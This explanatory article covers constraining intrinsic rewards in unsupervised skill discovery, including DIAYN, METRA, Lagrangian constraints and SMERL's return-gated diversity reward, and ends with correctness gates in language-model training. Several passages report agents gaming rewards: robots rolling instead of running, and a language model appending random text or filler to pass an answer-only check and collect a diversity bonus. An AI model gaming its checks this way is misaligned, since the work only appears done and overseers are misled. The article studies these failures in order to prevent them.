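# Safe unsupervised skill discovery in reinforcement learning: constraining intrinsic rewards to desired behaviour

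## What unsupervised skill discovery is and why it produces unsafe skills

Unsupervised skill discovery is a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns a set of distinct behaviours, or skills, without a reward for any particular task. The learning algorithm rewards the agent for behaving differently from one skill to the next, and a designer later selects, combines or fine-tunes the skills for a specific task. Most of the work uses simulated robots, such as a running cheetah or a four-legged walker. Because the reward depends only on how the skills differ, the agent tends to learn falling, rolling over and walking into hazardous areas as well as running and turning. Constrained versions add a condition meant to exclude such unsafe behaviours.

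### Policies, returns and skills

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent might be the controller of a walking robot. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called the state s, such as joint angles, speed and position, or a camera image. It then chooses an action a, such as a torque at each joint, and the environment, usually a physics simulator, produces the next state s′. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stopping point.

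After each step the agent receives a number called the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many algorithms discount this sum by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. Training adjusts the policy, in practice the weights of a neural network, to increase the expected return.

A designer usually supplies a task reward, which many papers call the extrinsic reward. For a robot, it might increase with forward speed. Writing a reward that produces the intended behaviour is slow and must be repeated for every new task. An intrinsic reward avoids this work because the learning algorithm computes it from the agent's own experience.

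Skill discovery gives the policy an extra input, a latent variable z. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws z from a fixed prior distribution p(z) and usually holds it until the episode ends. z may be a number from a short list or a vector with continuous coordinates. The resulting latent-conditioned policy, π(a|s,z), is a single network whose behaviour depends on z, and a skill is the behaviour it produces for one value of z. Before training, z has no meaning and skill 3 acts much like skill 4, so the intrinsic reward has to make the skills behave differently.

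### Paying for recognisable behaviour: DIAYN

A simple way to test whether two skills differ is to see if an observer who watches only the states can tell which one is running. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) turned this test into a reward in *Diversity Is All You Need*, and their method, DIAYN, remains a standard baseline.

The derivation starts from mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Between the skill Z and the state S, it equals the uncertainty about the skill before seeing a state, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

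I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

Here H is entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of a probability. H(Z) is therefore the average of −log p(z), and H(Z|S) is the average of −log p(z|s), where p(z|s) is the probability that skill z was running, given that the agent is in state s. Putting both into the first line gives

I(S;Z) = E[ log p(z|s) − log p(z) ]

where E is the average over skills drawn from the prior and over the states that those skills visit. Nobody can compute p(z|s) exactly, since that would take a sum over everything every skill might do. Eysenbach and colleagues put a discriminator in its place, a second neural network q(z|s) that guesses the skill from the state. The substitution can only lower the average. The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the guessed ones, and this is never negative. So

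I(S;Z) ≥ E[ log q(z|s) − log p(z) ]

An algorithm can compute the expression in brackets at every state, and it becomes the intrinsic reward:

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

Suppose there are five equally likely skills, so p(z) = 0.2. If the discriminator assigns a probability of 0.9 to the skill that is running, the reward for that step is log 0.9 − log 0.2 = log 4.5, about 1.50 with natural logarithms. A probability of 0.5 gives a reward of about 0.92, and a probability of 0.2, which is no better than chance, gives 0. A probability of 0.05 means the state looks like some other skill's, and the reward is about −1.39. The reward for a step cannot exceed log 5, about 1.61.

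Training alternates between the two networks. The policy learns to visit states where the discriminator recognises the skill, and the discriminator learns to recognise the skill from the states the policy has visited. The game is cooperative because both networks do better when the skill is recognisable. The complete DIAYN objective also rewards random actions within each skill. To stay recognisable while acting randomly, a skill must keep well away from the states that other skills visit, which spreads the skills out. The prior over skills stays uniform throughout training. Eysenbach and colleagues found that an earlier method, which learned the prior, soon sampled only a handful of skills.

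### Paying for distance: LSD and METRA

Because of the log 5 ceiling, a larger difference between skills earns nothing more once the discriminator is nearly certain. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, argued that mutual-information methods therefore settle on whatever differences are easiest to produce. On a simulated four-legged "ant", a version of DIAYN with continuous z learned to hold various postures on the spot. Eysenbach and colleagues, who drew z from a finite list, had reported an ant that jumped and walked in curves, so the outcome depends on the variant, although both give the agent an incentive to stop at small differences.

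A second family of methods pays for distance instead. It uses a learned map φ from states to a latent space with as many dimensions as z, and reads z as a direction in that space. The reward for a step from s to s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

The dot product is large when the step moves the agent far through latent space in the direction of z. If z = (1, 0), a step that shifts φ by (0.8, 0.3) gives a reward of 0.8, and a step that shifts it by (0, 1) gives no reward. When the rewards are summed over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel and leave (φ(end) − φ(start))·z, so for a given z the undiscounted return depends only on where the agent ends up in latent space relative to where it started.

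The map φ needs a limit, or training could inflate the reward by multiplying all values of φ by a thousand without making the robot move more. LSD (Park, Choi and colleagues) limits the distance between two states in latent space to the straight-line distance between the states themselves, so the only way to increase the reward is to change the state more. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) replaces the straight-line distance with the temporal distance, the smallest number of steps that leads from one state to the other, so φ may move by at most 1 between adjacent states. This also works for camera images, where straight-line distance has little meaning. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) shows that any non-negative function of two states can serve as the limit, so a designer can build preferences into it. *Learning Generalizable Skill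 Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) still uses the METRA objective unchanged as the foundation for its own improvements.

These rewards favour large, fast motion, as the temporal distance shows. After 200 steps the agent can be at most 200 steps from its start, and it gets that far only by travelling at top speed without a detour. If it instead moves slowly to a spot it could have reached in 50 steps, it has covered a temporal distance of 50 and can collect no more reward than that. *Constrained Skill Discovery* (Atanassov, Yu et al., 2024) described the same effect for LSD on a four-legged robot: the agent accelerates as hard as it can in whatever direction z indicates, and it learns no slow skills. Most hardware cannot execute such motions. The robot also passes through nearby places without ever learning to stay in them, which a later task may well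 require.

### Why neither reward separates useful skills from dangerous ones

The two formulas contain a discriminator, a prior, a map and a latent vector, but no term for damage such as a broken joint. Roboticists Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, arguing that an intrinsic reward carries no information about whether a behaviour is safe, stable or physically feasible on a real machine.

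The mutual information between skills and states stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling of the states, because it depends only on how well the states identify the skill. If every upright posture in a repertoire of skills were swapped for the corresponding upside-down one, the mutual information would not change.

The standard illustration is a simulated cheetah robot that learns to roll in all directions. It comes from *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025), where METRA's cheetah rolled more than half of the time in the state-based test. DIAYN's reward can also encourage rolling. Suppose that two of five skills both run to the right with similar gaits. The discriminator cannot tell them apart, so it gives each a confidence of 0.5, and each receives a reward of 0.92 per step. If one of them starts to roll instead, the two become easy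 to distinguish, confidence rises to 0.9, and both receive 1.50. Dangerous behaviours are often conspicuous, so this pressure is likely to recur whenever safe behaviours become hard to tell apart.

The distance reward gives the same reward for rolling to the right as for running to the right, provided that φ moves equally far, so the agent's behaviour depends on which is easier to learn. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, observed that METRA's four-legged robot moved mainly by rolling, since running requires coordinating many joints, which may take a very long time to learn. Rolling was not even the best solution by METRA's own measure, since robots that Kim and colleagues steered towards running covered more ground. The unsafe skill was partly a product of imperfect optimisation, but the reward also contained no penalty for it.

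Hazardous places attract skills for the same reasons. For small grid worlds, Eysenbach and colleagues proved that dividing the cells evenly among the skills is an optimum of their objective, if the term for random actions is left out. If some cells are pits, that solution still assigns them to a skill, which will spend its time there. METRA rewards skills for getting far from the start, even if what they reach is a hazard. Some harm does not show up in the state. DIAYN compares states and ignores actions, and Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robotic arm gripping a cup. If the cup does not move, an onlooker cannot tell how hard the arm is squeezing, so a grip that strains the motors earns the same diversity reward as a gentle one.

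Both rewards discourage some kinds of damage by accident. If every skill ends in the same broken condition, with all sensors dead, DIAYN's discriminator does no better than chance and the reward is 0. When the discriminator does better than chance, the reward is positive, so an agent loses reward if its episode ends early. A robot stuck in a ditch no longer moves through latent space and gets no reward from METRA. These effects deter only damage that stops the agent or makes its skills look alike. A robot that can still roll keeps getting reward, and wear will never stop it in a simulator that does not model wear.

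The designer can throw bad skills away after training if the repertoire was learned wholly in simulation and is short enough to inspect. DIAYN's own applications select among learned skills, either by having a later controller choose which skill to run for the next 10 or 100 steps or by starting fine-tuning from the skill with the highest task return. Discarding skills afterwards fails on a physical robot, which has to perform a fall in order to learn it. It also fails when z is continuous, since there is no finite list to prune, and when nearly every skill rolls, since little remains after pruning. In all these cases the designer has to apply the condition during training.

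### Constrained decision problems and the Lagrange multiplier

The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the intrinsic reward, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. If it is small, the agent still falls because the intrinsic reward outweighs the penalty, and if it is large, the agent may learn to stand still. A designer usually has a clearer idea of how much danger is tolerable than of how much diversity should offset one fall.

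A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) lets the designer specify how much unsafe behaviour is tolerable. Besides the reward, the environment supplies a separate cost signal for unsafe states or actions, for example 1 for each fall and 0 otherwise. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit d. In skill discovery, the intrinsic reward usually replaces the environment's reward, and the constraint may instead require the task return to stay above a threshold. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes the CMDP as the prevailing formalism for safety in reinforcement learning.

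The usual way to solve such a problem folds the limit back into a single score by means of a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight that may not fall below zero:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (C(π) − d)

J(π) is the policy's expected return and C(π) is its expected cost. Training updates the policy to increase L and updates λ to decrease it. While the expected cost exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and λ rises, which increases the penalty. λ falls back towards zero once the cost is below the limit.

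Suppose the limit is 0.1 falls per episode. One policy has a return of 300 and averages 0.6 falls per episode, and another has a return of 280 and averages 0.1. With λ = 0, the first policy scores higher. With λ = 50, it scores 300 − 50 × 0.5 = 275, and the second scores 280. The two scores are equal at λ = 40, so the safer policy scores higher once the penalty exceeds 40 units of reward per fall above the limit. Training finds the value of λ for the limit the designer chose.

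For any fixed λ, the agent receives the reward minus λ times the cost at each step, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can train it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) states that the procedure converges to the optimal policy in the limit of infinite data. That guarantee is weaker here because it applies to a fixed reward, whereas the intrinsic reward changes while the discriminator or φ is still learning.

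The limit in the formula applies to an average. A policy that falls in one episode out of ten satisfies a limit of 0.1, and so does a repertoire of ten skills in which nine never fall and the tenth falls every time. To make every skill meet the limit, a designer has to impose it separately for each z. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast such limits on averages with instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step and often require a separate safety filter that overrides the agent's actions.

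METRA already uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the change in φ between adjacent states within its limit of 1. This constrains the map φ but doesn't restrict what the robot does, so the presence of a Lagrange multiplier in an algorithm is not evidence that the algorithm is safe.

### What a designer may have in hand

A constraint needs information that the intrinsic reward lacks, and somebody has to supply it. A team may have a working task reward, or only a list of conditions that the robot must avoid. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025), which trains skills on physical robots, takes the second approach, using a set of safe states that the user defines by hand. Some teams find it easier to demonstrate or describe good and bad behaviour than to write a formula for it. People can also judge skills as they emerge. *COLLIE* (2026) relies on sparse human labels, and *Leveraging Human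 Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) considers both labels and preferences between behaviours. Cathomen and colleagues caution that earlier efforts at safer discovery often gave up some diversity or scalability.

In the table, the reference return is an estimate of the best task return the agent can achieve. A desirability weight is a score that multiplies the intrinsic reward and is high for wanted behaviour and low for unwanted behaviour.

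| What the designer has | Constraint it permits | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A task reward | Each skill's task return must stay within a set margin of the reference return | Dangers that do not lower the task return |
| A list of unsafe states | The expected cost, or the chance of reaching a listed state, must stay within a limit | Hazards that nobody listed |
| Examples or a verbal description | A desirability weight scales the intrinsic reward | Behaviour unlike the examples, or a wrong score |
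| Human judgements | A model learned from labels or preferences steers discovery towards what people want | Behaviour that nobody has judged, and inconsistent judges |

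## Paying the diversity reward only above a return threshold

A designer who already has a working task reward can require every skill to do the task reasonably well and let the skills differ only in how they do it. For a walking task, this excludes many of the behaviours that DIAYN finds, because a robot lying on its back gets little reward for forward speed. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) applied this idea in *One Solution is Not All You Need*. Their method, Structured Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning (SMERL), gives the agent the diversity reward only in episodes whose task return is close to the best achievable.

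Kumar and colleagues aimed for robustness rather than safety: they wanted an agent trained in one environment to cope when that environment changes. In their example, a person who has tried several paths through a forest can switch when a tree blocks the shortest one, while an agent that has learned only the shortest path is stuck. As a by-product, the return threshold excludes unsafe skills to the extent that they also perform badly at the task.

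### The constrained objective

Let R(π_z) be the expected task return of skill z, R* the reference return and ε the margin. SMERL's objective is

maximise I(τ;Z) subject to R(π_z) ≥ R* − ε for every z

Here τ is a trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions in an episode, so I(τ;Z) measures how much information an episode contains about the skill that produced it. The limit applies to each skill separately, not to the average over skills.

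Summing over all possible trajectories is infeasible, so Kumar and colleagues replace I(τ;Z) with the sum of I(S_t;Z) over the steps t of the episode, which DIAYN's discriminator can estimate. They describe this sum as a lower bound on I(τ;Z), but it can exceed I(τ;Z). With five equally likely skills, I(τ;Z) is at most log 5, about 1.61, while the sum over 200 steps can reach 200 times that. The average over the steps is a valid lower bound. For episodes of fixed length, the same policies maximise the sum and the average, so the error changes only the scale of the diversity term.

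### The gated reward and the training loop

In practice SMERL trains on an ordinary reward with a switch in it:

r_SMERL = r + α · 1[R ≥ R* − ε] · r_div

The agent receives the task reward r at every step. The diversity reward r_div is DIAYN's log q(z|s) − log p(z), and α is a fixed weight. The bracketed gate is 1 if the episode's return R reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. Kumar and colleagues take R* from an ordinary agent trained beforehand on the task, and in their main experiments they set ε to a tenth of R*.

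One pass through the training loop has six steps:

1. Draw a skill z from a fixed list, with equal probability for each, and draw a starting state.
2. Run a whole episode with the policy π(a|s,z), holding z constant. At each step, record the task reward and the probability that the discriminator gives to z, from which r_div follows.
3. Add up the task rewards to obtain the episode's return R.
4. Compare R with R* − ε. The gate opens for every step of the episode or for none.
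5. Compute r_SMERL for each step and update the policy to increase it. Kumar and colleagues use soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from stored past steps and also rewards some randomness in the actions.
6. Update the discriminator to give z a higher probability in the states that the episode visited.

The training loop enforces the objective's constraint only loosely. The constraint applies to a skill's expected return, but the loop decides whether to add the diversity reward based on the return of a single episode, which varies from run to run. A skill below the threshold learns only from the task reward, which pushes its return upwards but doesn't guarantee that it reaches the threshold, so a designer still has to check every skill at the end of training.

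### What the jump does to learning

Kumar and colleagues used α = 10 and five skills. In their Walker task a two-legged simulated robot has to move forward at a target speed for 200 steps, and the best skill had a task return near 890. At a discriminator confidence of 0.9, DIAYN's reward is about 1.50 per step, so the open gate adds about 15 per step, or roughly 3,000 per episode. The task itself pays about 4.5 per step. Suppose that R* is 890, which puts the threshold at 801:

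| Task return | Discriminator's confidence | Diversity reward over the episode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.9 | 0 (gate closed) | 800 |
| 802 | 0.9 | 3,008 | 3,810 |
| 890 | 0.9 | 3,008 | 3,898 |
| 802 | 0.95 | 3,116 | 3,918 |
| 802 | 0.05 | −2,773 | −1,971 |

Raising the task return from 800 to 802 crosses the threshold and adds about 3,010 to the total. Above the threshold, the task reward hardly matters. A skill that barely passes with a confidence of 0.95 scores higher than one with the full task return and a confidence of 0.9, so the agent gains by giving up task return for a little more distinctness. A designer should expect the skills to give up as much task return as ε allows, and should set ε to a loss that would be acceptable in every skill.

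Random variation between episodes softens the jump. If a skill's return has a standard deviation of 30 and averages exactly 801, the gate opens in half of its episodes and the expected diversity reward is about 1,500. Raising the average to 861 opens the gate in about 98% of episodes and adds about 1,400 to the expected reward. The expected reward therefore rises steeply rather than jumping, which leads the skill some way past the threshold. However, the learning signal is noisy. The same action in the same state may earn 15 in one episode and nothing in another, depending on what happens later, and the network that predicts future reward can learn only the average of the two.

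In the last row of the table, an episode passes the threshold but looks like it came from another skill. It receives a large negative diversity reward, so for a time the agent would score higher by doing the task badly enough to miss the threshold. The discriminator usually corrects this because it trains on the same states, but the penalty may slow the progress of a skill that has only just learned the task.

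Withholding the diversity reward below the threshold also limits what the agent can find. All five skills first learn the task from the same reward, quite possibly in the same way, before the diversity reward pushes them apart. If two good solutions lie close together, such as neighbouring paths across open ground, a skill can move gradually from one to the other while its return stays above the threshold. But if every behaviour in between fails the task, the diversity reward doesn't help the skill cross the gap, and the agent depends on chance exploration.

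### The robustness argument

Kumar and colleagues define two sets to show that diverse skills prepare an agent for changed environments, assuming finitely many states and actions. The MDP robustness set contains every changed environment whose optimal policy comes within ε of the best return when run in the training environment, and follows the same trajectories, with the same probabilities, in both environments. The policy robustness set contains every deterministic policy whose return in the training environment is within ε of the best. For example, a forest with a newly fallen tree belongs to the MDP robustness set if the best remaining path is only slightly longer than the blocked one, because the tree doesn't affect a walker on that path.

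Four propositions connect these sets to SMERL's objective:

- Proposition 1: the optimal policy of every environment in the MDP robustness set belongs to the policy robustness set. This follows from the definitions.
- Proposition 2: every policy in the policy robustness set is optimal in some environment of the MDP robustness set.
- Proposition 3: the designer wants a collection of policies that does as well as possible in the worst environment of the MDP robustness set, when the agent may pick the best policy for each environment. The same collection solves a matching problem posed wholly in the training environment, in which every policy in the policy robustness set must have a counterpart that is likely to produce its trajectories.
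- Proposition 4: with enough values of z, the skills that solve this matching problem are the ones that solve SMERL's constrained objective.

If all four conditions hold, training an agent to maximise diversity among near-optimal skills in one environment prepares it for every environment in the MDP robustness set, without training in any of them.

The proof of Proposition 2 is weak. It rescales the transition probabilities by a ratio of two policies' action probabilities, which can mean dividing by zero when the policies are deterministic, and it does not show that the trajectories stay the same. The claim can still be proved more simply by keeping the dynamics fixed and changing the reward so that only the chosen policy's actions are rewarded. That policy is then optimal, and its trajectories do not change.

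Proposition 4 is harder to apply because "enough" values of z means at least as many as there are near-optimal deterministic policies. A task with ten states and two equally good actions in each already has 2^10 = 1,024 such policies, while Kumar and colleagues trained only five skills on robots with continuous motion. They note that with fewer values of z, deciding which policies to include would require a measure of distance between trajectories, which mutual information does not provide. The proof also assumes deterministic dynamics, where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

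The requirement of identical trajectories excludes many realistic changes, such as a slippery floor or a weakened motor, that make every policy move differently than it did in training. The propositions also describe exact solutions of the constrained problem, whereas the training loop maximises a weighted sum with a switch. The theory is best read as explaining why the method can work when a change blocks one solution and leaves another intact.

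### Results on simulated robots

In a small flat arena, six SMERL skills reached a goal in the opposite corner by distinct routes, while nearly all of a plain SAC agent's trajectories followed the straight line. The main experiments used three tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The HalfCheetah robot had to reach a point ahead of it, and the two-legged Walker and one-legged Hopper had to move forward at a target speed.

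Kumar and colleagues trained every agent without disturbances and then tested it with one of three kinds of disturbance. They put an obstacle of varying height in the robot's way, applied a force to one joint from step 10 to step 15, or switched off some of the motors from step 10 for up to 100 steps. In each changed environment, they ran each of the five skills once, kept the one with the highest return and averaged its return over five further episodes. This procedure would be a drawback on hardware, because the robot has to try skills that may fail before it finds one that works.

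The comparison included plain SAC with one policy and with five values of z, and SAC+DIAYN, which adds the diversity reward in every episode regardless of return. It also included Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), which trains the agent against a second network that pushes the robot. Over three training runs per method, SMERL was at least as robust as both versions of SAC on every task and disturbance. RARL withstood forces and motor failures better than single-policy SAC but did worse with obstacles, even though it trained on five times as many steps. Nearly all the methods failed under the largest disturbances.

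The comparison with SAC+DIAYN isolates the effect of the gate, and its results are less uniform. SAC+DIAYN, which simply adds the two rewards, was comparable to SMERL or worse in most tests, but on Walker it did at least as well under motor failure and, to some degree, with obstacles. Kumar and colleagues tuned both methods' diversity weights on a single HalfCheetah run with one obstacle height, and chose 10 for SMERL and 0.5 for SAC+DIAYN. At a weight of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9, the diversity reward comes to about 150 per Walker episode against a task return near 890, so the robot has little reason to stop walking. On some tasks, then, a small weight can partly substitute for the gate. The gate allows a weight twenty times larger without the agent abandoning the task. The size of SMERL's advantage remains uncertain because each method had only three runs and the settings were chosen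 on one of the test disturbances.

According to Kumar and colleagues, SMERL stops helping once the best policy for the changed environment would have done poorly in the training environment, because the gate will have kept that policy out of the repertoire. On Walker, they applied forces of increasing strength and measured how poorly the best policy for each force did in the training environment. SMERL's return fell as that policy's training performance worsened. The trend fits their explanation but does not prove it, since a stronger push makes walking harder for any method. They expect SMERL to work best when a change is local, such as a few new obstacles, and another near-optimal route exists.

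### What a return threshold does not protect

The gate excludes a dangerous behaviour only if the behaviour lowers the task return by more than the margin. A walker that slams its feet down still passes if it moves at the target speed. So does one that walks well for 180 steps and receives no reward for the last 20, because this lowers its return by about 89 points, the whole margin in the Walker example. In theory, the ideal set of skills covers every near-optimal policy, including hazardous ones that lower the return by less than ε. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that SMERL learns several ways of optimising the task reward, so its predictability depends on how well that reward matches what the designer wants. If the task reward is badly written, the diversity reward gives the agent an incentive to find several loopholes, whereas an ordinary agent may find only one.

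The return threshold does not make training safe either. The algorithm computes the return after the episode ends, so it can only withhold the diversity reward from a robot that fell, not prevent the fall. Early in training, before any skill has learned the task, nearly every episode has a return below the threshold.

*DiscoDemo* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to put a banana in a bowl, stack cubes and insert pegs, each in several different ways. It gave the arm METRA's diversity reward only when the episode completed the task. Without this gate, the diversity reward swamped the task reward, a single point for completion, and the agent failed to learn the task. Recordings of the successful episodes were then used to train a second policy that works from camera images.

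An agent that never succeeds never reaches the return threshold, so it never receives the diversity reward. Park and colleagues therefore started training episodes near the end of successful human demonstrations, 20 per task, and moved the starting point earlier as the success rate rose. Averaged over four tasks, camera-based policies trained on the resulting varied data succeeded in 62% of simulated trials, against 40% for the best competing source of data, and in 78% of trials on the real arm, against 39%. The real-arm figures come from 20 trials per task. Success peaked at a moderate weight on the diversity reward and fell at higher weights, when the reward began to interfere with the task.

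Park and colleagues also checked the successful episodes for excessive contact forces and for knocking the bowl or board out of place. Without any further safety measure, 31% of the successful banana episodes passed these checks, as did 24% of those with one of the pegs. Adding a penalty for unwanted contact and jamming to the training reward raised the shares to 50% and 46%. About half of the episodes that satisfied the gate were still unacceptable, and they discarded these. They could do so because they needed recordings rather than skills to run on a robot.

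### Gates on correctness in language-model training

Language-model developers face the same trade-off between quality and variety. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers tends to make a model give nearly the same response each time, while a bonus for variety can make it produce nonsense. In this setting, each response corresponds to an episode, and its return is either the result of checking the final answer or a score from a reward model, a network trained to score responses. Most methods for handling this trade-off in language models compare several responses to one prompt instead of training separate skills.

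Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest test of the gate in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*. They trained a mathematics model with a bonus for responses that differ from the others in wording or formulas, and compared four ways of applying it. When they gave the bonus to all responses, or only to wrong ones, the responses grew very long, because adding length is an easy way to make them differ, and accuracy dropped sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth but left accuracy poor. Giving the bonus only to correct responses avoided both problems. The best version with this gate averaged 43.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 41.8 for the strongest other exploration method they ran.

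Hu and colleagues also offer a theorem that their bonus cannot change which policy is optimal, whatever its weight, but the theorem fails when the weight is large enough. By their own derivation, the bonus for a complete response reduces to the diversity of that response, so a large weight can let a wrong but unusual answer outscore a correct, ordinary one. The gate prevents this, and would be unnecessary in principle if the theorem held.

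*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) comes closest to SMERL, because it trains one model to respond differently under six numbered roles, which act as values of z. It sets a separate threshold for each prompt. A reward model scores five responses from a frozen copy of the original model, and the threshold is the lowest score plus a fraction of the difference between the highest score and the mean. Starting from the lowest score usually makes this threshold much more lenient than SMERL's, which is close to the best known return.

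*Forty Shades of Blue* compared the gate with simply adding the diversity reward at three weights. A weight of 1 made responses only modestly more varied, while weights of 10 and 100 gave large gains in variety but reduced accuracy when the model answered under its roles. With diversity as the only reward, accuracy under the roles collapsed. Training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with the gate raised its average accuracy without a role from 62.9% to 73.2% on seven general benchmarks and made its responses to open-ended prompts much more varied.

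The return threshold did not always preserve quality. When the model reasoned at length before answering, its quality score on one creative benchmark fell from 4.90 to 3.39 while variety tripled. Training also needed separate penalties for length, formatting and switching languages, and in some cases quality dropped without the language penalty. The reward model evidently scored some mixed-language responses above the threshold.

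A check that covers only the final answer is easier to exploit. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model trained for both correctness and diversity learned to solve a school mathematics problem and then append random text, which made its responses differ. A correctness gate would still have given the full diversity reward, because the answer was right. Multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between response and prompt led the model to switch to filler that superficially resembled the prompt. The problem did not occur when a reward model scored the whole response. For a robot, the equivalent is a task reward that covers the entire motion as well as the result.

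Other methods restrict the bonus in similar ways. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives correct responses extra reward for being improbable under the original model and leaves the reward for incorrect ones unchanged. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite training examples, measures diversity only among rewrites that preserve the task and gives no diversity reward when fewer than two do. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) multiplies quality by diversity, partly to avoid balancing two rewards on different scales. If quality is 0 or 1, multiplication also denies the bonus to wrong answers, but a correct response identical to all the others gets no reward, whereas SMERL would still give it the task reward.

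Simply adding the diversity reward to the task reward has worked in some cases. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model a numbered strategy as its z and added a mutual-information reward to the correctness reward. It used no gate, but it did penalise straying from the original model. On school mathematics problems, the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct rose by about 3% for two larger models, with no loss in single-attempt accuracy, but fell for a third, smaller model.

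*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) also uses a weighted sum, and identifies an advantage it has over a gated bonus. The usual training algorithm learns from differences in reward among responses to the same prompt. If all the responses are wrong, a correctness reward scores them equally and the model learns nothing from that prompt. An ungated diversity bonus still gives the responses different rewards, so training continues on hard problems, although the bonus then reinforces variety among wrong answers.

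## Estimating the reference return and setting the margin

SMERL's threshold is the reference return R* minus a margin ε. Nobody knows the best achievable return for a simulated robot, so designers estimate it from the return of an agent that has learned the task. They can train this agent beforehand and keep the estimate fixed, or train it alongside the skills and update the estimate during training.

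### A frozen reference from a separate agent

Kumar and colleagues describe SMERL's frozen reference as the maximum return of the previously trained SAC agent in the main text, but as its final return, from a single training run, in the appendix. These can differ considerably. Suppose the agent's return averages 890 with a standard deviation of 30, and the designer records 50 episodes. The highest return will typically be about 957, 67 points above the average. With a 10% margin, the threshold is 861 if the reference is the maximum and 801 if it is the average. Using the maximum therefore lets a skill fall only 29 points below the agent's average, instead of 89.

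The return of one final episode has no such upward bias, but it can easily be 30 points too high or too low. Averaging 50 episodes of the finished agent reduces the typical error to about 4 points. But checking whether another training run would have produced a better policy requires several runs.

The designer also has to measure the reference return in the same way as the skills' returns. Kumar and colleagues' policies choose actions partly at random during training and take the mean action during evaluation, which they found did not reduce performance. But on a task where this randomness lowers the return, a reference measured in evaluation runs would set a threshold that training episodes rarely reach.

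Training the extra SAC agent roughly doubles the compute time of a single SMERL run, since the agent and the run each take 6 hours on Walker and 1.5 hours on HalfCheetah on the graphics card that Kumar and colleagues used. The designer trains this agent only once per task, because the same reference serves later runs with other margins or diversity weights. However, the reference is frozen, so if the SAC agent stopped at a mediocre solution and a skill later surpasses it, the threshold does not rise.

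### A moving reference from one of the skills

*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) avoids the separate run by training one policy on the task reward alone. That policy's average reward is the reference, and every other policy must reach a fixed fraction α of it. This α is unrelated to the diversity weight that Kumar and colleagues also call α. DOMiNO enforces the requirement with Lagrange multipliers, but a gate could use the same reference.

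All the policies share one network, and each episode runs one of them at random. With ten policies, the reference policy therefore gets a tenth of the episodes. After each new trajectory, DOMiNO updates a running average v for the policy that produced it:

v ← d · v + (1 − d) · r̄

Here r̄ is the trajectory's mean reward per step, and the decay factor d determines how much weight older trajectories keep. Zahavy and colleagues used d = 0.9 for the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated movement tasks, and d = 0.999 for a separate two-legged walker. If the policy suddenly improves, the average moves 90% of the way to the new level in 22 updates with d = 0.9 and in about 2,300 with d = 0.999. The slower average is less noisy, reducing the standard deviation of independent fluctuations to about 2% of the original, compared with 23% for the faster one.

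Every average starts at 0, so at first every policy satisfies the requirement. The threshold stays low until the reference policy has learned the task. If that policy earns 50 out of a possible 890, any skill above 45 counts as near-optimal, and a walker that falls after a few steps may qualify. With SMERL's gate, that skill would immediately receive the full diversity reward. DOMiNO starts each skill with equal weights on the two rewards and changes them gradually, which limits the effect of a brief error. Rewarding diversity early can also help, because the skills spread out before they all settle on the same solution, but on a physical robot it rewards falling in distinctive ways.

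Zahavy and colleagues also tried using the highest average among all the policies as the reference. It performed about the same, because the reserved policy was usually the best one. This variant protects against the reserved policy getting stuck while another policy finds something better. But the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high. For ten equally good policies whose averages have a standard deviation of 7 points, the bias is about 11 points.

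Algorithms such as SAC, which learn repeatedly from stored steps, need extra bookkeeping when the reference return changes during training. An episode that met the threshold when the reference was 400 may fall below it once the reference reaches 890. The designer should store each episode's return and compare it with the current threshold whenever the algorithm reuses a step from that episode.

### What a wrong reference does

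The table shows how often two skills would open a gate at 0.9 R* if the best achievable average return were 890 and returns followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30.

| Estimated R* | Threshold | Episodes that pass, skill averaging 890 | Episodes that pass, skill averaging 650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 630 | nearly all | 75% |
| 890 | 801 | nearly all | almost none |
| 1,000 | 900 | 37% | almost none |
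| 1,050 | 945 | 3% | almost none |

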